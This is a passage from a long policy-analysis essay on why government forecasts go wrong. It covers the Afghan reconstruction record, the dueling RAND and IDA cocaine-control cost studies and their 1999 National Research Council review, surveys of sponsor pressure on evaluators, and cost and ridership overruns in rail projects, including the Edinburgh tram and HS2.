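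Evaluations of British, American, Danish and Canadian stabilisation programmes were usually negative, even though these governments had different agencies and budgets. Waste alone doesn't explain the failure either. SIGAR's final report identified between $26 billion and $29 billion lost to waste, fraud and abuse, or a little under a fifth of the reconstruction money. Its auditors surely missed some, but even if the true figure was twice as high, well over half of the money was spent as intended without producing a stable state.

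The forecasts should have covered whether the plans could be carried out. Zürcher found that donors had designed programmes around Afghan administrative capacity that was "largely imagined". USAID knew how few contracting officers it had, and it was well known that soldiers and diplomats went home after a year or so. A forecast that assumes a better-staffed agency and a more willing partner than the ones available is wrong, even if the plan would have worked well with them.

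The execution argument is stronger when applied to how the war ended. The Afghan army had been built to rely on American air support and on contractors to maintain its aircraft, and it collapsed when both were withdrawn in 2021. With a few thousand foreign troops and continued funding, the government might have lasted for years, though nobody can know. But officials had promised more at the start than a state that survives only with foreign support, and evaluators had been warning for a decade that the gains depended on outside money and staff.

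It is harder to tell how much of the official optimism was sincere. The public record includes accurate reports on the wrong indicators, evidence of political pressure for good news and at least one account of altered data, but it contains little about what senior officials privately expected when they approved each new phase. The Afghanistan War Commission may fill some of this gap. Congress created it in December 2021 to examine American decisions throughout the war, including the intelligence and military judgements behind them. Its final report was originally due in August 2026, but Congress extended its mandate that year.

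## Cocaine control studies in the United States and pressure from sponsors

In the 1990s two American research institutes, working for different sponsors, estimated the cost of reducing the country's cocaine consumption by 1%. Their estimates for interdiction, which means stopping drugs before they reach the United States, differed by a factor of six to twelve. Both sides in a long budget fight then had a study to quote. The two studies are a useful test of whether sponsors get the answers they want, which the Afghan record left unclear.

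### RAND's case for treatment

The first study, RAND's *Controlling Cocaine* (Rydell and Everingham, 1994), compared treating heavy users with three ways of reducing supply. The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) and the US Army sponsored the work, along with RAND's drug research centre, which used Ford Foundation money.

In their model, seizures, arrests and prison sentences raise dealers' costs, which dealers pass on in higher prices, and the higher prices reduce consumption. Treatment reduces consumption directly. The model calculates how much extra the government would have to spend in one year to prevent the use of about three tonnes of cocaine (1% of annual consumption) over fifteen years, after discounting later reductions.

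| Programme | Share of 1992 spending | Cost of a 1% reduction | Savings in crime and lost work per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-country control | 7% | $783 million | $0.15 |
| Interdiction | 13% | $366 million | $0.32 |
| Domestic enforcement | 73% | $246 million | $0.52 |
| Treatment of heavy users | 7% | $34 million | $7.46 |

Rydell and Everingham calculated the figure for domestic enforcement from the effect of enforcement on cocaine prices. Spending $246 million more would add about $750 million to dealers' costs, or 2% of the $37.6 billion that users spent on cocaine each year. They assumed that consumption falls by 0.5% for every 1% rise in price (a price elasticity of −0.5), so a 2% price rise reduces consumption by 1%.

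Spending $34 million on treatment pays for about 19,500 courses at $1,740 each. The average course lasts 0.3 years, and 80% of patients are off drugs while it lasts. This prevents roughly 5,000 person-years of heavy use, or 0.6 tonnes of cocaine. The other 2.4 tonnes, four-fifths of the benefit, come from the estimated 13% of patients who don't return to heavy use after treatment. In the model, they account for 20,000 fewer person-years of heavy use over the next fourteen years, or about eight discounted years each.

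Rydell and Everingham tested this. Even if treatment had no lasting effect, using it to reduce consumption by 1% would cost about $170 million, less than the $246 million needed through enforcement. For enforcement to be as cost-effective as treatment, price would have to affect consumption seven times as strongly as they assumed. They concluded in their summary that the advantage of treatment over enforcement was "not in question".

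They were more careful about whether any of the programmes was worth the money. They wrote that treatment might be the best of four good programmes or only the least ineffective of four bad ones. But they also suggested cutting supply control and expanding treatment, and estimated that treating every heavy user once a year would halve consumption by 2007. For that estimate, they extrapolated from 19,500 extra courses of treatment to 1.7 million heavy users, many of whom, they acknowledged, might not want treatment.

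### The Pentagon's study of interdiction

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that works mainly for the Pentagon, conducted a study partly to re-examine RAND's findings. According to the chairman of a congressional subcommittee, Defense Secretary William Perry requested the study in 1994. Barry Crane, Rex Rivolo and Gary Comfort published it in 1997 as *An Empirical Examination of Counterdrug Interdiction Program Effectiveness*.

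The IDA team looked for the effects of interdiction in past cocaine prices instead of modelling dealers' costs. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999) describes their method. The Drug Enforcement Administration keeps records of what its undercover agents pay for cocaine. The team sorted these purchases by date, divided them into batches of 100 and took the median price per pure gram in each batch. They then marked the dates of eight major interdiction operations on a graph of these medians.

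Cocaine prices had fallen steeply through the 1980s, by a roughly constant percentage each year. In 1989 the fall slowed abruptly, and several short-lived rises followed. The IDA team attributed all of these changes to interdiction. They calculated that cocaine would have cost about $35 a gram instead of $55 if prices had kept falling at the earlier rate, so interdiction had raised the price by about 60%. With an elasticity of −0.5, this would lower consumption by 30%. Interdiction cost $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so they put the cost of each 1% reduction in consumption at $30 million to $60 million.

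This calculation has problems even if interdiction caused the whole price gap. An elasticity describes small changes, and if it stays at −0.5 throughout a 60% price rise, consumption falls by about 21%, not 30%. The cost of a 1% reduction then rises to between $48 million and $96 million. The IDA team also divided the total effect by total spending, which gives an average. A government deciding whether to spend more needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve, which could be much less than the average if the best operations are already running.

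Both teams used the same elasticity for users' response to prices, but they disagreed about how much interdiction raises prices. Reducing consumption by 1% requires a price rise of about 2%. By RAND's estimate, achieving this through interdiction would cost $366 million, while IDA's estimate implies a tenth of that or a little more. IDA did not estimate the cost of treatment, which RAND put at $34 million for the same reduction. Even if IDA's figures were right, interdiction would only have been about as cheap as treatment, so IDA's study gave Congress little reason to prefer interdiction.

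### The 1999 review

ONDCP asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, to assess both studies. The economist Charles Manski chaired the committee and edited its report with John Pepper and Yonette Thomas. According to the National Research Council, the committee asked whether the findings were credible enough to deserve weight in national drug policy, and did not expect them to meet textbook standards of science. It judged each study separately, without trying to reconcile them.

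The committee first criticized IDA's price data. Undercover agents buy cocaine to build criminal cases, so their purchases are not a random sample of the market. Researchers generally agreed that the records showed long-term trends well enough, including a roughly sixfold fall in price between 1983 and 1990. But IDA's argument depended on short-term movements, which could come from changes in what the agents bought. Cocaine costs nearly four times as much per gram in small quantities as in large ones. If dealers always charged $80 a gram for small purchases and $20 for large ones, a batch with 55 small purchases and 45 large ones would have a median price of $80, while a batch with 45 small and 55 large would have a median of $20. The index would fall sharply although no dealer had changed a price. The IDA team said they had taken care to avoid major changes of this kind, but gave no details.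 They also gave no margins of error, so readers could not tell whether the rises on the graph were larger than chance would produce.

The committee then asked how IDA had chosen the eight operations. A military historian had identified ten major ones, and IDA dropped two after further examination showed that they were not major in themselves. If someone had judged an operation "major" partly because prices rose afterwards, the match between operations and prices would not be evidence that the operations raised prices. IDA staff said the committee might need classified information to understand the study fully, so a subcommittee attended a secret briefing in December 1998. Neither the briefing nor the written material explained what made an operation major, or whether anyone had decided this before seeing the results.

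The weakest assumption was that prices would have continued along the exponential curve without interdiction. The National Research Council found no basis for this, because nobody knew why prices had fallen so fast in the 1980s or why they later levelled off. Demand might have changed, American courts were imprisoning many more drug offenders, and Colombian authorities had broken up the Medellín cartel at about the time of the largest price change. In 1995 Peru began shooting down aircraft suspected of carrying coca base to Colombia, and the IDA team credited this with a rise in American prices. But the team's own graphs showed that the traffic had already been declining for more than two years, and that the decline had sped up sharply about six months before the shooting began. American prices also returned to their earlier level by mid-1996, although the flights had not recovered. Traffickers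 had apparently found other routes, or something else had been affecting the price.

The National Research Council committee regarded RAND's model as a serious attempt to describe the cocaine market, but it found no evidence for many of the assumptions about how the drug was produced, sold and used. Plausible changes to these assumptions, it said, could reverse the main conclusions. The committee also called RAND's use of data on treatment outcomes seriously deficient. The data came from the Treatment Outcome Prospective Study, which followed people who had entered treatment but did not assign anyone to it at random. People who enter treatment and stay in it may be the ones most ready to give up drugs anyway, in which case treatment would not account for all of the 13% who left heavy use.

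RAND disputed this verdict. In *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study*, Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham (2000) argued that most of the criticisms either came from an incomplete understanding of the model or, once accounted for, made no important difference to its findings. An earlier paper on the model, *Enforcement or Treatment?* (Rydell, Caulkins and Everingham 1996), had passed peer review at *Operations Research*. The committee may have been wrong on some points, but a better understanding of the model would not supply the missing comparison group for treatment.

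The committee found that neither study could show whether treatment or interdiction was better. It did not find that treatment was poor value or that interdiction was useless. Nobody has since tested the predictions well enough to say which team was closer. More than a decade later, Manski (2013) complained in *Drug Control Policy in an Uncertain World* that the country still could not evaluate its drug policy because it had invested too little in data and research.

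### Incredible certitude

Manski uses the two studies as an example of what he calls incredible certitude, which is making precise predictions from assumptions too doubtful to support them. When two such studies contradict each other, he calls them "dueling certitudes", even though the reasoning in each can be logical. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) explains that researchers combine data with assumptions to reach conclusions. With the same data, stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but are less believable, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

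His remedy is for researchers to work out what follows from each set of assumptions they find credible and to report the whole range. In IDA's case, interdiction might have caused all of the price gap after 1989, half of it or none. If it caused all of it, a 1% reduction costs $30 million to $60 million by IDA's arithmetic. If it caused half, the cost about doubles. If it caused none, no amount of interdiction would achieve the reduction. The price data could support little more than a range from $30 million to infinity, which would have been very little help to Congress.

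RAND's estimates do better under this test. If treatment has no lasting effect, it costs $170 million instead of $34 million. The IDA team's estimates of elasticity went up to −0.73, and at that value the cost of domestic enforcement drops from $246 million to about $168 million. Treatment could therefore cost anywhere from about a seventh as much as enforcement to about the same. The two cost the same only on a very pessimistic view of treatment, so on these two assumptions alone treatment still looks like the better choice. The committee also doubted other assumptions, which would widen the range. Rydell and Everingham had charted the combinations of assumptions at which enforcement would become more cost-effective than treatment. But Lee Brown, the director of ONDCP, told Congress in 1995 simply that RAND had found treatment to be the most cost-effective approach.

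Manski attributes incredible certitude largely to incentives. Journals prefer strong, new findings, and the public wants simple answers. He repeats a possibly invented story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Some economic consultants likewise believe that policymakers can't cope with ambiguity. Manski doubts this, because surveys show that most ordinary people can give sensible probabilities when asked.

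Official forecasters can be inconsistent in how they report uncertainty. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office predicted that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, without giving a margin of error. For the following decade it gave a broad range, explaining that people's health, insurance and medical care could all change in ways that were hard to predict. Manski points out that they could change just as easily in the first ten years.

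Ranges still depend on judgement. Manski accepts that credibility is subjective, so an analyst with an interest in the result could choose assumptions that keep the range narrow. A government also still has to choose a policy, and Manski suggests trying different policies on randomly chosen groups and moving people to the ones that work. This would be fairly easy with treatment programmes but much harder with interdiction, because a blocked route affects the whole American market and leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

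### Whether the sponsors explain the disagreement

Each study's findings suited one of its sponsors. The Pentagon, which helped carry out interdiction, sponsored the study that found interdiction cheap. The Clinton administration wanted to spend more on treatment, and ONDCP had sponsored a study that favoured treatment.

Other details are harder to explain by pressure from sponsors. The Army helped pay for RAND's study, which reached unfavorable conclusions about interdiction by the Army and other agencies. RAND had also started the work before Bill Clinton took office. *Cocaine Control* (Rydell, 1992) gave preliminary results of the same comparison under George H. W. Bush, whose "war on drugs" had greatly expanded interdiction. ONDCP later requested the review that discredited a study it had helped to fund, and an agency that only wanted support for its policy would not do that.

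IDA's sponsor belonged to an administration whose drug strategy the study undermined. Republicans in Congress accused the White House of suppressing the study. The accusation is in the title of the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *Review of the internal administration's study critical of Clinton drug policy* (1998), the record of a hearing in October 1996. The title shows what the subcommittee's leaders believed, but they were the president's opponents a month before an election. Even if they were right, White House pressure on publication would not explain why the IDA team reached its conclusion.

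The difference in methods alone could have produced the disagreement. RAND added up the costs that seizures and arrests impose on dealers, so leaving out any harm to traffickers would make interdiction look less effective. IDA attributed every departure from a falling price curve to interdiction, which would make it look more effective. A sponsor might choose a research team because it knows the team's methods, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses his investigation. But the reports don't show how the sponsors chose their researchers or whether anyone asked for changes to drafts, so the match between sponsor and result is only a reason for suspicion.

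The researchers' later behaviour fits Manski's explanation at least as well. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-844* records that in 1998 Crane and Rivolo testified to senators considering a bill to expand interdiction. They disclosed that the Defense Department supported their work, and said that stopping drug flights in Colombia would shut down the cocaine industry. Henry Hinton of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the same hearing that years of work and billions of dollars had not materially reduced the supply of drugs, because traffickers adapted quickly. His office had no interdiction budget to protect. But Crane and Rivolo may have been sincere, since they had spent years looking at graphs that seemed to prove their point.

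### What researchers say about pressure

More direct evidence comes from *Evaluation under Contract* (2014), a survey of about 200 researchers who had worked on UK government contracts. The LSE GV314 Group, staff and students at the London School of Economics who ran the survey, looked for pressure at each stage from designing the research to drafting the report. Officials did press for politically useful results, for example by asking for changes to drafts, but the group found limits to how far this pressure shaped the findings. Officials had less need to falsify anything when they could already influence the questions and methods.

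Michael Morris and Brenda Clark surveyed members of the American Evaluation Association for *You Want Me to Do What?* (2013). Of the 940 who answered, 42% had at some point felt pressure to misrepresent their findings. The pressure came most often from the body that commissioned the evaluation, and evaluators were usually asked to make the results look better than they were. Pleger and colleagues (2017) compared this survey with research from the UK, Germany and Switzerland and found that such pressure was common in all four countries. The surveys used different questions and samples, so they are poor evidence of which country has the most pressure.

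The 42% is the share of evaluators who had ever felt pressure, so the share of evaluations affected could be much lower. If each evaluator had done twenty evaluations, each with an independent 2.7% chance of pressure, 42% of evaluators would have felt it at least once. The true rate is probably higher than 2.7%, because many of those affected reported more than one occasion. The survey may overstate how many evaluators have felt pressure, because only 940 of the association's several thousand members responded, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to do so. But it may also miss researchers who soften their drafts before a client sees them, because they may never come under pressure.

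Pressure does not always make a report worse, because a commissioner who asks for a change may have spotted a real mistake. Pleger and Fritz Sager therefore proposed in 2018 that researchers separate influence that improves an evaluation from influence that distorts it. Surveys that count requests for changes without making this distinction will overstate the harm. They are also weak evidence of how often pressure led to wrong published findings, since evaluators who gave in have a reason not to admit it.

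### The Troubled Families dispute

A British dispute in 2016 shows how the body that commissions a study can influence what the public hears without changing the findings. After riots in English cities in 2011, David Cameron's government started the Troubled Families programme, which paid councils by results to help 120,000 families with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. By 2015 ministers were claiming that councils had "turned around" 99% of the families.

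The government had hired a consortium led by the consultancy Ecorys to evaluate the programme, and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research analysed its impact by comparing families in the programme with similar families outside it. The institute found no consistent evidence of a significant effect on jobs, benefits, crime or school attendance. In August 2016 the BBC reported that the government had suppressed the evaluation. The government published it that October, and parliament's Public Accounts Committee later criticised both the delay and the phrase "turned around".

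The two results are compatible. Councils counted families whose circumstances had improved enough to qualify for payment, but some of those families would have improved without help, as families in crisis often do. The programme's head, Louise Casey, complained that the researchers had played down the limits of their study. The councils' data did have gaps and the follow-up was short, so the study could have missed a real effect, but it did not support the 99% claim.

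A second programme began in 2015, and its evaluation had better data and a longer follow-up. In 2019 the government reported that about 1.7% of children in the programme were in care roughly two years after joining, compared with 2.5% of similar children outside it. Fewer adults and teenagers had gone to prison or youth custody, and the government estimated £2.28 of benefits for every pound spent. The families were not assigned at random, so hidden differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Because the second programme had different rules and more families, its success does not prove that the first one worked.

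## Rail and tram forecasts in Britain and the United States

Railway forecasts are much easier to check than forecasts about cocaine, because a new line has a published estimate, a final cost and a count of passengers. Governments have also built enough lines for researchers to compare forecasts with results across dozens of projects. The forecasts have mostly been too optimistic, but not everywhere or by the same amount, and researchers still disagree about why.

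### Ten American projects

In 1989 Don Pickrell, an economist at a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, compared forecasts with results for ten urban rail projects that the federal government had helped fund. They were metros in Washington, Atlanta, Baltimore and Miami, light rail lines in Buffalo, Pittsburgh, Portland and Sacramento, and small automated "people movers" in the centres of Miami and Detroit. Pickrell used the forecasts that local officials had when they chose rail over cheaper options such as better buses.

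After inflation, nine of the ten projects cost more to build than forecast, with overruns from 13% in Sacramento to 106% for Miami's people mover. The ridership forecasts were worse. Washington's metro came closest, with 28% fewer passengers than predicted, while Miami's had 85% fewer. Pickrell found that unexpected changes in things like population, jobs and petrol prices explained only a small part of the shortfall in most cities. He put much of the blame on the funding rules. The federal government usually paid most of the construction cost, so a city lost little if its line was a poor investment, and a city with a modest forecast could lose the grant to another city.

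Pickrell's study was itself a commissioned assessment, and the Reagan administration, which was in office for most of the work, wanted to spend less on new rail lines. Supporters of the projects fairly objected that some lines were too new to have built up their full ridership. They also objected that he had ignored later forecasts, which were closer to the results. This objection is weaker because those forecasts came after officials had chosen rail.

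The Federal Transit Administration reviewed newer lines in 2003 and 2007 and found that ridership was still below forecast on average, but by less than in Pickrell's sample. By then the agency was checking cities' forecasting models more closely, which may partly explain the improvement.

### The larger samples

The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues collected data on many more projects, in up to 20 countries. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg 2005) summarises the results. The cost figures exclude inflation and compare each project's final cost with its budget at the time of the decision to build.

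| Forecast | Projects | Average result compared with forecast | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail construction cost | 58 | 44.7% higher | 38.4 |
| Bridge and tunnel construction cost | 33 | 33.8% higher | 62.4 |
| Road construction cost | 167 | 20.4% higher | 29.9 |
| Rail passengers | 25 | 51.4% lower | 28.1 |
| Road traffic | 183 | 9.5% higher | 44.3 |

The team had both cost and passenger figures for twelve urban rail projects. On average, these projects cost 40.3% more and carried 47.8% fewer passengers than forecast, so construction cost per passenger was roughly 2.7 times the forecast (1.403 / 0.522).

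Road traffic forecasts were also often wrong, half of them by more than 20%, but about as many were too low as too high. Perhaps rail promoters had more reason to exaggerate, because they were competing for a few large grants. It may also be harder to predict how many drivers will switch to a train that doesn't exist yet than how fast existing traffic will grow.

Flyvbjerg points out that the errors in rail estimates vary too much for a government to rely on the estimates to pick the best projects. Some planners argue that it still can if every estimate is too low by about the same proportion. But with a standard deviation of 38 points, one rail project could easily overrun by 10% and the next by 80%, and the government couldn't tell from the original estimates which was which.

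He also reports that cost estimates had not improved in 70 years, or traffic forecasts in 30, despite better models and more experience. But 58 rail projects from many countries and decades are a small sample for detecting a trend, and the later American reviews suggest that ridership forecasts can improve. Some forecasts have been far too low. The line from Stirling to Alloa in Scotland, which reopened in 2008, carried well over twice as many passengers as its planners had predicted.

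### The dispute over causes

Flyvbjerg attributes inaccurate forecasts mainly to optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation, and thinks misrepresentation matters more where political pressure is high. He argues that if planners were making honest technical mistakes, they would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and would get better with practice.

Flyvbjerg has some direct evidence that forecasters shade their numbers. For *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), which the Department for Transport published, he and the consultancy COWI interviewed people who had worked on British projects. One local planner told them that planners often knew a budget was too low but found it hard to tell politicians, because a high cost would hurt the chances of national funding. In the 1980s the American planning scholar Martin Wachs had heard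 similar stories from forecasters whose clients wanted better numbers.

The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, came to a similar view in *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013). It concluded that over-optimism could be unconscious or deliberate, and that there were strong incentives for it and only weak penalties. The people who approve a project have often changed jobs by the time it runs into trouble. Those responsible for major defence projects, for example, typically changed jobs every two to three years. The auditors drew these lessons from their own past reports, so they could not say how much of the over-optimism was deliberate.

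The best-known critic of Flyvbjerg's account is Peter Love, a construction researcher in Australia. In 2018 he and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published an attack on it with "fake news" in the title. They objected to its baseline, its treatment of changes in scope and its choice of projects.

The measured overrun depends heavily on the baseline. In an earlier study of 276 Australian construction and engineering projects, Love and other colleagues found an average overrun of about 12%, measured from contract award. Suppose a council approves a tram line at £100m, signs a contract for £130m and ends up paying £145m. The overrun is 45% from approval but only 12% from the contract. Contract award is the better baseline for judging the builder, but approval is better for judging the appraisal, because that is when the council relied on the forecast.

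Changes in scope are a harder problem. When a government approves a project, the design is often a sketch, and the finished line may have more stations or have to meet new safety rules. Love argues that comparing the estimate at approval with the final cost therefore means comparing different projects. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that scope changes are so common that a competent forecast should allow for them. This seems right for a budget, since taxpayers pay for an extra station whether or not the forecast included it. But it doesn't follow that whoever left the station out was biased or lying.

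Flyvbjerg's sample was also not random, because his team could include only projects with usable records. He considers his figures conservative, while Love doubts that they apply to projects in general. Averages also vary by country, and Chantal Cantarelli and her colleagues found that Dutch rail projects overran by only about 11% on average.

In 2013 the economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau offered another explanation, the optimizer's curse, which can produce overruns without bias or lying. Suppose a ministry picks the cheapest-looking of three schemes that would really cost the same. If the errors in the estimates are honest and equally likely in both directions, the chosen estimate will be too low seven times out of eight. That is close to the nine in ten transport projects that Flyvbjerg found had cost more than estimated. But selection would produce an average overrun of 45%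 only if the honest errors were very large and the schemes nearly identical, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

Better records could settle much of this dispute. When a line is finished, an auditor could work out what the original design would have cost at the prices paid. If a line forecast to cost £100m cost £145m, and the original design would have cost £125m, £25m of the overrun was underestimation and £20m was added scope. Measuring overruns on every project in a country from both approval and contract award would show how much the choice of baseline matters. To test for misrepresentation, researchers could compare American cities that paid different shares of their own construction costs. If cities spending mostly federal money made worse forecasts for otherwise similar lines, incentives would be the likely reason.

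### How reference class forecasting works

A planner can correct for an error without knowing its cause. The Department for Transport's 2004 guidance shows how reference class forecasting does this:

1. Choose a class of similar finished projects. For rail, the guidance used 46 projects.
2. Work out how far each one overran, and rank the results to get a distribution.
3. Decide what risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable.
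4. Read off the overrun that only this share of past projects exceeded, and add it to the estimate as an "uplift".

Half of the rail projects overran by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The table applies the rail uplifts to £449m, the 2007 base estimate for the Edinburgh tram, before any allowance for risk.

| Accepted risk of exceeding the budget | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £629m |
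| 20% | 57% | £705m |
| 10% | 68% | £754m |
| 5% | 80% | £808m |

The acceptable risk of a cost overrun depends on who is paying. A national ministry with fifty projects can budget for a 50% risk on each, because savings on some will help pay for overruns on others. A city that will build one tram line in a generation can't offset an overrun this way, so it needs a budget with a lower risk.

The UK Treasury had already introduced a rougher correction, based on Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). The Treasury had hired Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy, to compare the planned and actual performance of large projects over the previous twenty years. The British averages mentioned at the start, including the 47% overrun on capital spending, come from this study.

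The study's account of its data shows that two of the other averages are weak. The 41% overrun on operating spending comes from outsourcing contracts alone. The 2% shortfall in benefits is oddly small and barely a measurement, because some business cases never stated what benefits they expected and most projects had no later appraisal to check them. The researchers often had to rely on their own judgement or an interviewee's opinion. The capital figure is better, but they had to drop 30 of the 80 projects they considered for lack of information.

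Mott MacDonald also found that privately financed projects had an average capital overrun of only 1%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one for conventional projects, because the consultancy measured private projects from the full business case and conventional ones from an earlier stage, when the design was less complete. Flyvbjerg and Love disagree over the same question of which baseline to use.

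The consultancy recommended an upper and a lower uplift for each type of project, such as 66% and 6% for unusual civil engineering projects and 44% and 3% for standard ones. Planners were to start with the upper uplift and reduce it as they dealt with the causes of past overruns. For unusual projects, for instance, an inadequate business case accounted for 35% of the upper uplift. A team that had fully fixed this problem could subtract 35% of 66, or about 23 points, and use an uplift of 43%.

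In practice, the team itself decides whether it has fixed the problem, so the optimism that the uplift was meant to remove can return. Flyvbjerg warned planners in the 2004 guidance to reduce an uplift only if they had firm empirical evidence.

### The Edinburgh tram

Edinburgh's council set up a company, Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), to build a tram line from the airport through the city centre to Newhaven. Scottish ministers offered up to £500m and the council promised £45m. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes what TIE did with the official uplifts.

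TIE classified the tram as standard civil engineering, arguing that Britain had forty years of experience with light rail. This lowered the starting uplift from 66% to 44%. But the standard group in Mott MacDonald's study consisted of three road projects. TIE then cut the uplift to 24%, citing its progress in managing 237 identified risks. The consultancy Arup had reviewed the business case for one of the planned lines in October 2004 and warned that TIE's way of averaging its risk reductions had probably made the uplift too low. The later business case still didn't fully explain the cut.

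In May 2005 the planners claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within the available funding, which was 54% higher than their base estimate. About a fifth of projects in the rail reference class had overrun by more than 54%. The risk was therefore at least four times what the planners claimed, and the reference class figures had been available to them for a year.

By the final business case of December 2007, TIE had dropped the uplift. It relied instead on a quantitative risk analysis, in which staff listed the things that could go wrong and estimated the probability and cost of each. A computer simulated thousands of combinations to produce a range of total costs. TIE set its allowance at the level it expected to be enough 90% of the time, and argued that this was more cautious than the official rule of taking the average result of the analysis and adding 6% of the risk-adjusted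 cost.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this for the whole scheme, including a planned branch to Granton. The base cost of £528.4m plus the average risk estimate of £38.6m comes to £567m. Adding 6% of that total, or £34m, to the risk estimate gives an allowance of £72.6m. TIE's figure, which was supposed to be more cautious, was £51.6m.

However, following the rule would have added only £21m. The 6% was Mott MacDonald's lower bound, and judging by the rail records, TIE needed an allowance of about 70% to have the confidence it claimed. The official guidance was therefore also too optimistic at this stage. Anyone can check the arithmetic, though Flyvbjerg has an interest in this conclusion because he developed the rival method and advises governments on it.

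| Date | Estimated cost, airport to Newhaven | Allowance included |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | £484m | 24% for risk and optimism bias |
| 2006 | £500m | 12% for risk |
| 2007 | £498m | 15% of construction cost for risk |

Removing the 24% allowance from the 2005 figure leaves about £390m, so the base estimate rose by almost £60m in two years. The total hardly changed because the allowance shrank. This shift could be innocent, because part of any allowance should become known costs as bids come in. But the total never rose above the £500m that ministers had offered, which should have made a reader suspicious.

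The Edinburgh tram opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and stopped at York Place in the city centre instead of Newhaven. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Hardie reported in September 2023. Its *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* put the cost of the shortened line at £835.7m, 53% over the £545m budget. The council had reported £776.7m, which left out items such as compensation to businesses and the cost of borrowing. The inquiry expected the total to exceed £1,043m with the extension to Newhaven.

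Hardie thought TIE had a sensible plan. TIE would finish the design and move the underground pipes and cables first, so that contractors could offer a firm price for the track. But TIE signed the main contract in May 2008 with the design incomplete and the pipes still in the way, on terms that made it pay for most later design changes. The price of the main works rose from £239m to £427m, although the line had become shorter. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, the project failed because TIE did not carry out its plan.

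Some of this was predictable from other cities. TIE originally allowed about 14 months for moving the pipes and cables, and later 18. The same job had taken about two years in Manchester and Birmingham, on much shorter stretches of street. Those two projects were enough to show that the schedule was unrealistic, though they are not a proper reference class.

The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* shows how a reasonable procedure can give a misleading figure. Hardie did not criticise how TIE identified the risks for the final business case. But the analysis assumed that the design and the pipe works would be largely complete before TIE awarded the main contract, and by autumn 2007 it was clear that the design would not be. Hardie found that TIE should have told the council this clearly but instead concentrated on getting the contracts signed, and the councillors approved the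 tram with a risk allowance calculated for a less risky project.

Hardie's evidence also suggests that TIE's staff believed some of their own optimism. When someone proposed an extra £25m for design changes, McGarrity, a TIE manager, replied, "ALARM BELLS ALL OVER THE PLACE". Hardie concluded that nobody at TIE had understood that TIE bore the risk of those changes under its agreement with the contractors. By the time TIE signed the contract, it had reduced the allowance from about £49m to £31m. The Herald reported that Hardie also blamed TIE for underestimating the cost by not following the guidance on optimism bias.

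Edinburgh offers some evidence for each side of the dispute over causes. The unfinished design supports Love's point that early estimates describe immature projects. But the line got shorter, so added scope can't explain the overrun, and the planners knew the design was unfinished. Flyvbjerg and Budzier, writing before the inquiry reported a higher cost, put the overrun at 52% after inflation. More than a fifth of the rail projects in the 2004 class had larger overruns, so bad luck isn't needed to explain Edinburgh's.

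Hardie recommended that the business case for any future light rail project should allow for optimism bias (The Edinburgh Reporter, 2023). The council had already done this for the extension to Newhaven, whose £207m budget included £50m for optimism bias. The extension opened in June 2023 at about the budgeted cost. One short line doesn't prove that the method works, particularly as the builders could learn from the first line's mistakes.

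### HS2

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. The government originally planned to extend it to Manchester and Leeds. The first estimate for the whole network was £32.7bn in 2011 prices, and trains were due to run from 2026, according to LBC's *HS2 could cost more than £100bn and may not open until 2039*.

The appraisal included the official correction for optimism bias. According to a commentary published by the LSE, the planners started with the highest recommended uplift, then reduced it step by step as they identified risks and planned how to deal with them. The commentary argues that this misunderstands the purpose of the uplift, although planners using Mott MacDonald's method were supposed to do something very similar. But having a plan to manage a risk does not show that anyone has managed it, and earlier planners presumably had plans too.

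The benefits were also doubtful. The National Audit Office reported in 2013 that the estimated benefits for business travellers relied on data more than ten years old, and that the passenger forecasts assumed standard fares instead of premium ones. High Speed 1, the line from London to the Channel Tunnel, had already attracted fewer passengers than expected, partly because cheap airlines and ferries competed with it.

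The government cancelled the northern sections in stages between 2021 and 2023. In May 2026, after a year-long review, it announced that the remaining railway would cost between £87.7bn and £102.7bn in 2025 prices, compared with a previous range of £35bn to £45bn in 2019 prices. It attributed a third of the increase to inflation and the rest to work missing from the original plan, underestimation and inefficient delivery (Transport for London, *Transport Secretary ends 'era of neglect' on HS2 with thorough reset*, 2026). The midpoints of the two ranges imply a rise of roughly 60% after inflation. This is close to the 57% that a fifth of past rail projects had exceeded, so the 2004 table would have shown that such an overrun was quite possible.

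The government now expects the first HS2 trains to run from Old Oak Common in west London to Birmingham between 2036 and 2039. The full route from Euston should open between 2040 and 2043. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) puts completion 3 to 13 years later than previous estimates.

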